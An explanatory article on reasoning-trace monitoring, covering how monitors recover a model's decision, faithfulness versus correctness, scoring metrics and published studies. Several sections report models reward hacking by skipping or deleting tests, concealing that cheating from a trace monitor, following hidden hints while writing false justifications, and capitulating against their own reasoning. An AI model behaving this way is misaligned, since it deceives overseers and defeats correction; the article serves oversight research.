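# What a model's reasoning trace shows about its decision, and whether it shows that the decision is correct

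## What is a reasoning trace, and what is a monitor asked to find in it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It is mostly ordinary prose, from a few lines to tens of thousands of words long, in which the model sets up the problem, tries approaches, abandons some and settles on a result. A monitor is a person or another model that reads the trace to judge something about the model. A monitor can usually tell what the model concluded, but it is harder to tell whether the conclusion is right. How much harder depends on the reader and the work, and this matters to anyone who hopes to rely on AI for work that few people can check.

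### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token passes through a fixed number of layers. That limits how many steps the model can take in a row before it produces a token. Writing lets it take more, because it can read back what it has already written. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI developers and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the reasoning trace as working memory, because a long enough series of steps that depend on one another has to pass through the text at some point. They add that people may not be able to understand the text, and that it may leave out some of the relevant reasoning.

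Models learn to use this memory mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such method in detail. The lab's first model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It made 16 attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a rule compared the final answer with the known one, or a compiler ran the code against test cases. For format, the reasoning had to be between the right tags. The score did not depend on what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer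 although the score did not reward length.

DeepSeek-AI did put some pressure on the traces of its next model, DeepSeek-R1. It added a reward for keeping to one language, because the earlier traces had mixed English and Chinese. It also applied a safety model to the reasoning as well as the answer. Neither the reward nor the safety model checked whether the steps were true.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards from process rewards. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. A process reward is the sum of the scores for each of the T steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. The outcome reward needs only one check per attempt and is easy to compute when the answer is known, but it doesn't show which step caused the success or failure. Step scores give more guidance, but they are harder to collect and easier for the model to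 exploit if the scoring is slightly off. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it feared the model would exploit them and because retraining them takes extra resources.

A pure outcome reward gives full marks to a trace with a false step that ends at the right number, and no marks for accuracy to a careful derivation with a slip in the last line. Training on this reward might still produce sound steps, since they help a model reach the right answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small open models and 40 reasoning tasks. One measure, sufficiency, was whether a second model, given the trace with its answer deleted, reached the same answer with and without the original question. For the main model, sufficiency fell during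 training on 17 of the 40 tasks, and it rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had gone up by more than 50 points. A little training on good example traces beforehand fixed much of this, so the weakness comes from the reward and isn't inherent to reasoning models.

### Who reads traces, and what for

Most readers of reasoning traces are now AI models. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use models as monitors during training, testing and deployment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement as one frontier model reviewing another's actions and reasoning text. The internal system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes on the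 network's activations, which are its internal numerical states. It then uses a model reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, in that order, before people respond.

These monitors mostly look for misconduct. Korbak and colleagues note that models that exploit a flaw in their reward or sabotage a task often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". They also think traces can give early evidence of a model's goals and help spot broken tests. In most of this work, the monitor needs to recover the model's decision, meaning what it is about to do and on what grounds.

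AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives a wider list of things for a monitor to find, which includes mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. A model that makes an honest mistake does not write that it is making one, so the monitor has to know enough about the subject to recognise the error.

### Four questions about one trace

A model is asked how many metres of fence are needed to enclose a flower bed that measures 3 metres by 6 metres. Someone who reads its reasoning trace can ask what the model decided, whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer (faithfulness), whether the written steps are true and support the conclusion (validity), and whether the answer is right (correctness).

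In every row below the model's decision is 18, and anyone can see that it is. The other three properties come apart.

| Case | What the model computed | What it wrote | Faithful | Valid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All well | Added the four sides | 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 6 = 12, 6 + 12 = 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cover story | Multiplied 3 by 6 | 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 6 = 12, 6 + 12 = 18 | No | Yes | Yes |
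| Lucky method | Multiplied 3 by 6 | "The fence is length times width, so 3 × 6 = 18" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missed clause (one long side is against a wall and needs no fence) | Added the four sides | 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 6 = 12, 6 + 12 = 18 | Yes | Yes | No: it is 12 |

The lucky method works because a 3-by-6 rectangle has the same number for its area and its perimeter. It would fail on nearly any other flower bed. The "all well" and "cover story" rows contain the same written text, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model or an experiment on it. A reader can spot the missed clause only by going back to the question.

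That row needs a small qualification. If a trace's steps are true and establish its conclusion, the conclusion must be true. A valid trace can therefore accompany a wrong answer only if its steps establish the answer to a related question (here, the length of the bed's whole edge), or if the model reports a different answer from the one it derived.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic school-maths problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. On problems of the length seen in training, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which were longer, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantity.

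The evidence on faithfulness is less direct. Yu and colleagues cut traces short at successive points and measured how much the model's probability for its final answer changed. By the end of training, it barely changed on 18 of their 40 tasks, which suggests that the model had settled on the answer before it wrote any reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar test, in which cutting a trace at a step that looked like after-the-fact narration preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting it at a matched step elsewhere. But the same paper also finds real changes of mind midway through traces on some harder tasks.

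Some wrong answers also come with steps that appear correct. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model judge checked each step of one model's attempts at AIME 2025. It found a faulty step in two attempts with right answers, and no faulty steps in four attempts with wrong answers. Given the logical point above, the judge probably missed errors in some of those four.

### What the reader gets to see

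*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the material available to a monitor into four access tiers, ordered by distance from the model's computation: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation the user reads. Each step away from the computation can remove information a monitor needs or add misleading information.

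Activations leave out least, but nobody can simply read them. Researchers fit probes, which are small classifiers, and get answers to narrow questions.

The raw trace omits whatever the model worked out without writing it down, and that amount is growing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems with no written working that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some architectural changes, and predicts that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill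 and colleagues, 2026), also finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

The reasoning that models write down has generally been readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model grade the traces of five reasoning models on hard problems. It scored legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer), and every model averaged above 95% on both. Neither score measures correctness, however. The study used only traces that ended in a right answer, and a muddled argument can get full marks for legibility if a person can follow it.

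A summary of the trace loses more information than the raw trace does. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs return only a summary, and according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the hidden reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the summary. Li and colleagues point out that a summariser may cut the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that could show a reader how confident the model was, and may make the argument look more coherent than it was. For example, if a model first multiplied 3 by 6, doubted itself, and then added up the sides, the summary might contain only the addition. An explanation written for the user can omit or tidy up even more, since its purpose may be clarity, compliance with policy or persuasion. Li and colleagues argue that these losses can occur but did not measure them. Their experiments used activations and raw traces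 from open models.

### Four properties that oversight claims run together

Access is about what the monitor has in front of it. Li and colleagues separately distinguish four properties that people may have in mind when they call a model's reasoning "transparent":

- Reasoning visibility: there is some reasoning text to look at. This is a fact about disclosure and implies nothing about accuracy.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: a written step matches the internal computation. The activations must carry the content of the step, and that content must help to cause the output.
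- Mechanistic localisability: researchers can find a compact part of the network that, when they alter it, changes the behaviour in a predictable way. A computation can be perfectly real and still too spread out for this.
- Behavioural monitorability: a particular monitor, using the trace or the response, detects a particular property better than a baseline does, on cases held back for the test.

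Correctness falls under the last item on the list, as one of the properties a monitor might have to detect. The model's decision is another. Li and colleagues' two experiments suggest that the same monitor, given the same trace, may detect one well and the other badly. In one experiment, a monitor spotted every answer that a misleading hint had changed. In the other, a panel of models judging security analyses could not beat the baseline.

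*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability in much the same way and stresses that it depends on the reader as well as the text. In its example, a model reports its reasoning faithfully but in French, and the monitor fails because it knows no French, even though the trace contains everything it needs. A monitor judging correctness can fail similarly when the reasoning uses graduate-level topology that it doesn't understand. Guan and colleagues also hold that monitoring does not require faithfulness, only that the monitor can predict the property it is looking for from what it reads.

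### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor reads ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and marks each one "correct" or "wrong". Its accuracy is the share of marks that are right. A monitor that marks every answer "correct" without reading any of them scores 70%. This is the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common label, and an accuracy figure means little without it. If a model gets 95% of its problems right, a monitor can be 95% accurate by marking every answer "correct".

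Two further measures reveal the sleeper's failure. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. For comparison with the sleeper, a second monitor flags two of the three wrong answers but also two of the seven right ones.

| Measure | Always says "correct" | Flags 2 of 3 wrong and 2 of 7 right answers |
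|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7/10 = 70% | (2 + 5)/10 = 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0/3 = 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Specificity | 7/7 = 1 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (0.67 + 0.71)/2 ≈ 0.69 |

Guan and colleagues prefer to score a monitor by multiplying its sensitivity by its specificity. A monitor that never flags anything then scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. They avoid plain accuracy because models differ in how often they show the behaviour in question, so a monitor's accuracy can change from one model to the next even when the monitor has become no better or worse.

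Many monitors give a score, such as a suspicion level from 0 to 100, instead of a verdict. The usual measure for these monitors is AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for flagging varies. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong answers and seven right ones, for example, make 21 such pairs. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 18 of them, the AUC is 18/21, or about 0.86. Random guessing would again give 0.5 on average. AUC measures only how well the scores rank the answers, so it doesn't show whether judgments stated with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

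A monitor with good balanced accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If ten of 1,000 answers are wrong, a monitor with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9 catches nine of the errors but also flags 99 of the 990 right answers. Whoever follows up its 108 flags will find a real mistake in about one of every twelve.

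## How well can a reader recover the decision from the trace?

On multiple-choice questions, a model can usually identify another model's conclusion from its reasoning trace without seeing the question. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, as a judge. They gave it up to 6,000 characters of a trace and a list of the valid option letters, but not the question or the right answer. The judge had to reply with the letter that the reasoning concluded, whether or not it was correct, or N if there was no clear conclusion. The researchers then compared the letter with the answer key.

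Qwen3-32B, the judge, had also written many of the traces, so it might have read too much into them. As a check, the researchers gave 260 traces to GPT-4o with the same prompt. The table below cross-tabulates the trace's conclusion and the model's final answer, and shows how often the two judges picked the same letter.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace concludes the right answer | Both right: judges agreed on 99 of 100 | "Unfaithful capitulation": judges agreed on 86 of 100 |
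| Trace concludes a wrong answer | Right answer despite the trace: not part of the check | Both wrong: judges agreed on 56 of 60 |

The judges agreed on 93% of the traces in the "both wrong" cell, so a mistaken conclusion is nearly as easy to identify as a correct one. Agreement was lowest where the trace was right and the answer wrong. GPT-4o found no clear conclusion in 13 of those 100 traces and chose a different letter in one, which suggests these traces were more ambiguous than the rest. Two models can share a misreading, but with four to ten options to choose from, they would rarely agree by chance.

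### When the answer departs from the trace

In that study, Li, Krishnan and Padman got the wrong answers by arguing with the model. They asked a question, recorded the answer, and then pushed back eight times without offering new evidence. In some messages they simply expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), in others they claimed expertise or said that most people disagreed, and in two they suggested a particular wrong answer. They then looked at the first turn on which a model that had started out right gave a wrong answer.

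In about half of these first capitulations, Qwen3-32B's trace still ended with the right answer (50.7% on a set of general-knowledge questions and 50.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test). In one example, the question was where tonsillar tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its trace and settled on C, which was correct, but then gave the user D.

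These percentages are based on 67 and 40 capitulations, so the true rates could plausibly be from the mid-30s to the mid-60s. The rate was lower, at 32% of 25 cases, on school arithmetic problems, where the last line of the working is practically the answer. With its reasoning mode switched off, the same model gave in more than twice as often, but what it wrote before answering supported the right answer in only 13% to 15% of first capitulations. Reasoning apparently made the model less likely to give up a right answer under pressure, but also made it possible for the trace to support one answer while the model gave another.

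Making a model's answer match its trace can lower accuracy. Whenever the judge's letter differed from the model's answer, Li, Krishnan and Padman had the model write a new answer anchored to the letter in the trace. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the general-knowledge questions and 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro. On the general-knowledge set, 13% of the rewritten answers went from wrong to right, and 56% went from right to wrong. Their explanation is that a model under pressure discusses both the user's wrong option and the right one in its trace, so when it is told to follow the trace, it picks the wrong option about as often as the right one.

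That is probably only part of the explanation. A rewrite can spoil an answer only if the answer was right beforehand, so in many of the disagreements the trace presumably reached a wrong conclusion and the answer was right. Such cases do not seem to have been rare, since a separate test in the same paper used 197 of them, compared with 80 in which the trace was right and the answer wrong. The judge can detect that the trace and the answer disagree, but it can't determine which is right without an answer key.

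That separate test looked for the point at which a model with a right trace switched to a wrong answer. The researchers stopped the model just after its trace and checked which option letter it was most likely to produce next. In 84% of the cases with a right trace and a wrong answer, that letter was the correct one, so the switch happened while the model was writing its reply. This was most common when the user had named a wrong option.

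### What the trace adds to the answer

A monitor that reads both the trace and the answer may be getting all its useful information from the answer. The authority-hint study by Li, Ma and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. They took 398 questions from two multiple-choice tests and added a line to each saying that a Stanford professor had reviewed the question and favoured a particular option, which was always wrong. DeepSeek-14B, a small open reasoning model, chose the professor's option on 112 of them. It had answered 48 of those correctly without the hint, so the hint plausibly changed its answer.

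The monitor, GPT-5.4, read the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer. It correctly classified all 22 cases, 11 in which the hint had changed the answer and 11 in which it had not. But the final answer was the professor's option in every changed case and the correct option in every unchanged case, so a rule based only on the final answer also classified all 22 correctly. The monitor may well have understood the traces perfectly, but this test can't show whether it did.

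The traces are a less reliable guide. Of 30 traces that the researchers could label clearly, 73% mentioned the professor as a consideration. The hint had changed the answer in only nine of the 30, so at least 13 of the mentions were in traces where the model considered the professor's view and still answered correctly. A monitor that flagged every mention would raise many false alarms.

Li, Ma and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the hint took effect. They copied activations from a run without the professor into one with the professor, to see whether this restored the model's preference for the right answer. One search found a promising site, but follow-up tests did not confirm it. The researchers could therefore tell that the hint had changed an answer, but they could not confirm that the trace described how.

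### Plans to cheat

A trace is most useful when it contains a plan that is not obvious from the model's actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes such a case from the training of a model in the class of o1 and o3-mini. The model had to complete a partly written program so that all its tests passed. It found ways to pass them without doing the work, and two of these tricks spread to nearly all of the training environments before the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them. In one trace, the model planned to add a function that makes the test program skip every test, then did so in its next action.

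OpenAI used GPT-4o with a simple prompt to monitor the training run. A version that read both the model's actions and its traces caught far more cheating than one that read only the actions. Unlike the authority-hint test, this comparison isolates what the trace contributes. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also describes reading traces as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

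Here the monitor needs to know only the decision. A plan to skip the tests is misconduct whatever the program was supposed to do, so a monitor can flag it without knowing how to write the missing code. Reading the trace should help more as the work gets longer. OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, which a reviewer could easily miss but a sentence in the trace might reveal.

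The same study shows how a developer can lose this advantage. When OpenAI lowered the model's reward each time the monitor flagged its trace, the model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the model discusses possible causes of a failing test at length in its trace, then deletes the check that was failing. The monitor saw only the trace, and anyone who also looked at the edit could have spotted the deletion.

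### Influences that go unmentioned

A reader can see that the model chose option C without knowing that a note in the prompt caused the choice. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were harmless, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Others were meant to be more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers checked that a hint had affected the answer before looking for it in the trace.

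Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and DeepSeek-R1's was 19%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning in hard maths and coding problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

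Anthropic then rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in over half of the test environments it mentioned this in fewer than 2% of its traces. Often it wrote a false argument for the wrong option instead. Anthropic notes that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. Exploiting these hints took no planning, whereas cheating on a programming task usually requires some, which may be why OpenAI's model wrote about its cheating so much more openly.

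These models are now old. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six types of misleading hint. The models followed the hint to its wrong answer in 10,506 cases. Young searched the trace and the final reply separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
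|---|---|
| Trace and reply | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The trace contained hint-related words in about 88% of cases and the reply in about 33%. The share of cases with these words only in the trace varied widely by model. It was 20% for Qwen3.5-27B and 95% for Step-3.5-Flash, although length limits cut off some of Step-3.5-Flash's output. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash's trace contains an explanation of why option A is correct, followed by a statement that the supposed answer key gives C and a decision to go with C. The user sees only the letter C. On a question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's trace contains evidence for one option, but its reply justifies another with a medical mechanism that appears nowhere in the trace.

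The 88% figure doesn't show that traces have become much more honest since 2025. Young searched for listed words, whereas Anthropic asked whether the trace admitted to using the hint. Young calls word-matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but some of the listed words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can also appear in ordinary reasoning. The method clearly affects the result. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the relevant words were missing from both places in only 2.4% of cases, but in Young's companion study, a model judge that read the full traces rated only 53.9% of the responses to this type of hint as faithful.

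### Decisions that never reach the page

Some models need to write less than others to do the same work. OpenAI linked this unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, which shows up as lower perplexity, a measure of how badly the base model predicts text. In the same study, OpenAI also tracked how far a model can control what its trace contains. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this control. OpenAI treats unwritten reasoning and control over the trace as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

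The link with perplexity is awkward for developers because lowering perplexity is a major aim of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link and wants every frontier lab to publish the relationship for its own models.

A reader can still recover some decisions when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. If a model answers "C" with no working, the reader knows what it decided but not why. Missing reasoning is a more serious problem with an agent that acts over many steps, because a plan that never appears in the trace becomes visible only when the agent carries it out. There are already signs of this. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, which reports that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of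 earlier models.

Even a full and readable trace may not reveal what the model is about to do. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor reading the trace falls short. In one of them, the monitor reads the beginning of a trace by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. On one competition problem, Qwen reached the answer 16 and then checked it 13 times without changing it. Any reader could have said that the answer would be 16, but it would have been harder to predict which check would be the last.

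The researchers had Qwen continue each excerpt 50 times and, to make the labels reliable, kept only excerpts where at least 45 continuations agreed. Half of the excerpts in the final test were about to end, but GPT-5.2 monitors tuned on other kinds of problem labelled 93% to 100% of them "about to end" and did worse than chance overall. Probes on Qwen's activations did far better, with AUCs above 0.90 even when their training data contained no maths. A simple word-frequency classifier, which saw only the text, also beat the monitors, so the text contained at least some evidence that GPT-5.2 did not use.

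*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a paper on the same nine tasks, reports that human reviewers and monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance either. No single method did best on every task. The researchers looked for tasks where reading the trace fails, so the results do not show how often it fails in ordinary use. Their tasks mostly concern things that a model has no reason to write down, such as when it will stop or how someone has tampered with its reasoning.

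### Training traces to reveal the output

If a trace loses information about what a model decided, training might restore it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its trace is informative about its output. The method needs no labels for good or bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

The model makes several attempts at a question x. For an attempt with trace z and output o, the reward is

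r = (1/L) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

where L is the length of the output, p(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives this output after this trace, and p̄(o | x) is the average probability of the same output over all the traces in the group. The reward is high when the output is likely after its own trace and unlikely after the others. Averaged over many attempts, this estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace tells a reader about the output beyond what the question already does.

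Suppose a model writes four traces for the flower bed that needs 18 metres of fence. It adds the sides correctly in two of them and concludes 18, but makes a slip in the other two and concludes 20. After each trace, it outputs that trace's conclusion with probability 0.9 and the other answer with probability 0.1. The average probability of "18" over the four traces is then 0.5, so each correct trace scores log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, if the output counts as one token. Each wrong trace gets the same score. A vague trace that left the model equally likely to answer 18 or 20 would score about zero on average.

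The full method also caps the highest rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces, and penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without that penalty, the model could raise its reward by learning to use an unrelated phrase as a private code for "18".

Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which made them less complete. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a science test while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The monitorability score combined a model judge's ratings of legibility and coverage, neither of which measures correctness. Bakker and Anwar (2026) add in a summary post that traces and outputs became more consistent with each other across the settings they tested.

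The study measured correctness mainly to check that the training did not make the model worse at its tasks, and accuracy on two of the tests held steady or improved. Its monitors looked for cheating and unsafe responses, not for wrong answers in general. The theory behind the training objective doesn't single out correctness either. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), if training only ever adds information about the output, some property of the output must become easier to detect, but it is not guaranteed to be the property a monitor is looking for.

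A coding experiment comes closest to testing correctness. Anwar and colleagues started with a small model that had learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests it could see, and to hide the faults from a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify these programs. From the trace alone, the monitor caught 1.4% of them before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer traces explain little of the gain, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of such programs when a model was rewarded just for writing more.

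## Why does knowing the decision not settle whether it is right?

A model's reasoning trace usually contains its answer, so a reader can usually find the decision there. Whether the answer is right depends on the question, the answer and the facts. A trace may include a claim that the answer is right, but the reader has to check that claim like any other. For the 3-by-6-metre flower bed, "18" is right however the model reached it.

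A reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power would therefore have no use for the trace, because Q and A are enough to work out Y. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; Z | Q, A) = 0

If a reader knew all the facts and could do every calculation, the question and the answer would be enough to tell whether the answer is right, and the trace would add no information about that. Real readers have limited knowledge and can't do every calculation, so a trace can still help them.

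### What a trace can do for a limited reader

A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it carries about something else. By this measure an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader can actually use. The usable information that X carries about Y is

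I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true value) that any method in V achieves without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves with X. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

A reasoning trace can also help a reader check whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime and answers "no", and its trace contains the line 83 × 97 = 8,051. A reader who would never have found those factors can confirm the answer with one multiplication. A reader with unlimited computing power could have found them from the question alone, so the trace gives that reader no new information about whether the answer is correct.

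A trace lets a reader with limited ability check an answer if it breaks the check into steps that the reader can do. A trace that contains only "I recall that 8,051 is composite" doesn't do this, and neither does a proof that relies on a theorem the reader can't assess. A trace may also contain indirect clues, such as hesitation, about how likely the answer is to be right, but these don't amount to a check.

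### Misreading the answer and misjudging it

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* splits a monitor's error into two parts. Its monitor reads the prompt and the trace but not the output, so it has to predict the output and then judge it. The paper compares this monitor with an ideal one, which knows exactly how likely each output is after a given trace and how to judge it. The practical monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most

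√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap is how far, on average, the monitor's estimates of the model's answer probabilities are from the real probabilities, given the question and the trace. The elicitation error is how far, on average, the monitor's verdict on an answer is from the true verdict. Both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two sets of probabilities match.

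The flower bed with one long side against a wall needs only 12 metres of fence, but the model's trace ends with 18. A monitor that predicts the model will answer 18 has no information gap. If the monitor also overlooks the wall and marks the answer correct, its mistake is entirely elicitation error.

The "information gap" measures how badly the monitor predicts the answer, not how much the trace leaves out. An uninformative trace limits even the ideal monitor, and the paper gives a separate bound for this. The trace can raise the ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | Q)) over what it could achieve from the question alone. For correctness, this bound may not rule out anything. Suppose a model gets a question right on 70% of attempts and always states its answer in the trace. The ideal monitor scores 70% without the trace, by always saying "correct", and 100% with it. That gain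 of 30 percentage points is far below the bound, which is about 110.

When the trace states the answer, nearly all the difficulty comes from the elicitation error. According to the paper, this error is likely to dominate anyway, because current models are not good at hiding their reasoning in code. The paper also notes that a model monitoring its own traces has no information gap, since it can predict its own answers. But if the model got the answer wrong because it lacked some knowledge, it still lacks that knowledge when it acts as the monitor.

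A monitor can have all the relevant material and still misjudge an answer, as a case from the security experiment by Li and colleagues shows. A model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. This is wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Three model judges accepted the claim even though they had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Both human reviewers rejected it.

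The theory assumes that the property in question depends only on the prompt and the output. Correctness usually does, but validity also depends on the trace itself. The assumption can also fail when the model looks something up while reasoning. If a user asks how warm it is in Oslo now and the trace contains a thermometer reading, that reading is evidence about the world that is in neither the question nor the answer.

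One of the paper's experiments comes close to testing correctness. A small model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned its task reward if the translation compiled. It could cheat by writing a trivial statement unrelated to the original. The model also earned a reward for satisfying a monitor, and the researchers tracked how much the trace revealed about the output and how accurate the monitor was. In two other settings, where the cheat was to write code for the visible tests or to give a negative number as the answer, the two measures rose and fell together during training (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87). For the Lean translations the correlation was −0.1, perhaps because the monitor had to understand the mathematics to tell a faithful translation from an empty one. Errors in the ground-truth labels, which another model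 supplied for the Lean test, could also have weakened the correlation.

### Sound steps from a false premise

If a model has no tools or outside data, everything in its trace comes from the question, what it learned in training, and chance. It can work out new facts from the question and what it learned, but it can only guess at facts it wasn't given, didn't learn, and can't work out.

Suppose a model calculates the maximum dose of a drug for a 60 kg patient. It uses a limit of 5 mg per kg and gets 300 mg, but the real limit is 3 mg per kg, so the answer should be 180 mg. The multiplication is right, so a reader who doesn't know the real limit can't find the error by reading the trace.

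A false premise can also come from the question. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired consistent engineering problems with versions made flawed by changing one piece of data or one premise. It describes models that solve the consistent version and still return numbers for the flawed one. The paper recommends an answer format that lets the model report a flawed problem, or a separate check that can reject the answer.

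A consistency check can miss such an error. *VeriSimpl* (2026) describes a system that checks mathematical models of business problems. In one case, the model had left raw-material costs out of the profit. The system hid one production quantity at a time and calculated it from the remaining numbers and the reported profit. These checks passed because the numbers were consistent with the wrong definition of profit. When the system calculated the profit from the problem's text, it got the right figure and rejected the solution. But on another attempt, the system left out the same costs itself, and the wrong solution passed.

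Errors like this do a lot of damage when later work depends on them. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of research mathematics done with an AI system, reports that a subtly wrong reduction of one problem to another "looks exactly like one that is right". An unchecked mistake spread into later results, and the contradiction appeared far from where the mistake was made. The mathematician found it most productive to ask which independently known quantity a result had been checked against.

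### When the reader makes the same mistake

A reader can also solve the question again and flag the model's answer if the two disagree. Suppose the model and the reader are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers never coincide, the reader flags every wrong answer and passes the 70% of right answers where it also gets the question right. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. If the two always give the same answer, the reader never flags anything and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, even though it still gets 70% of the questions right.

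Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

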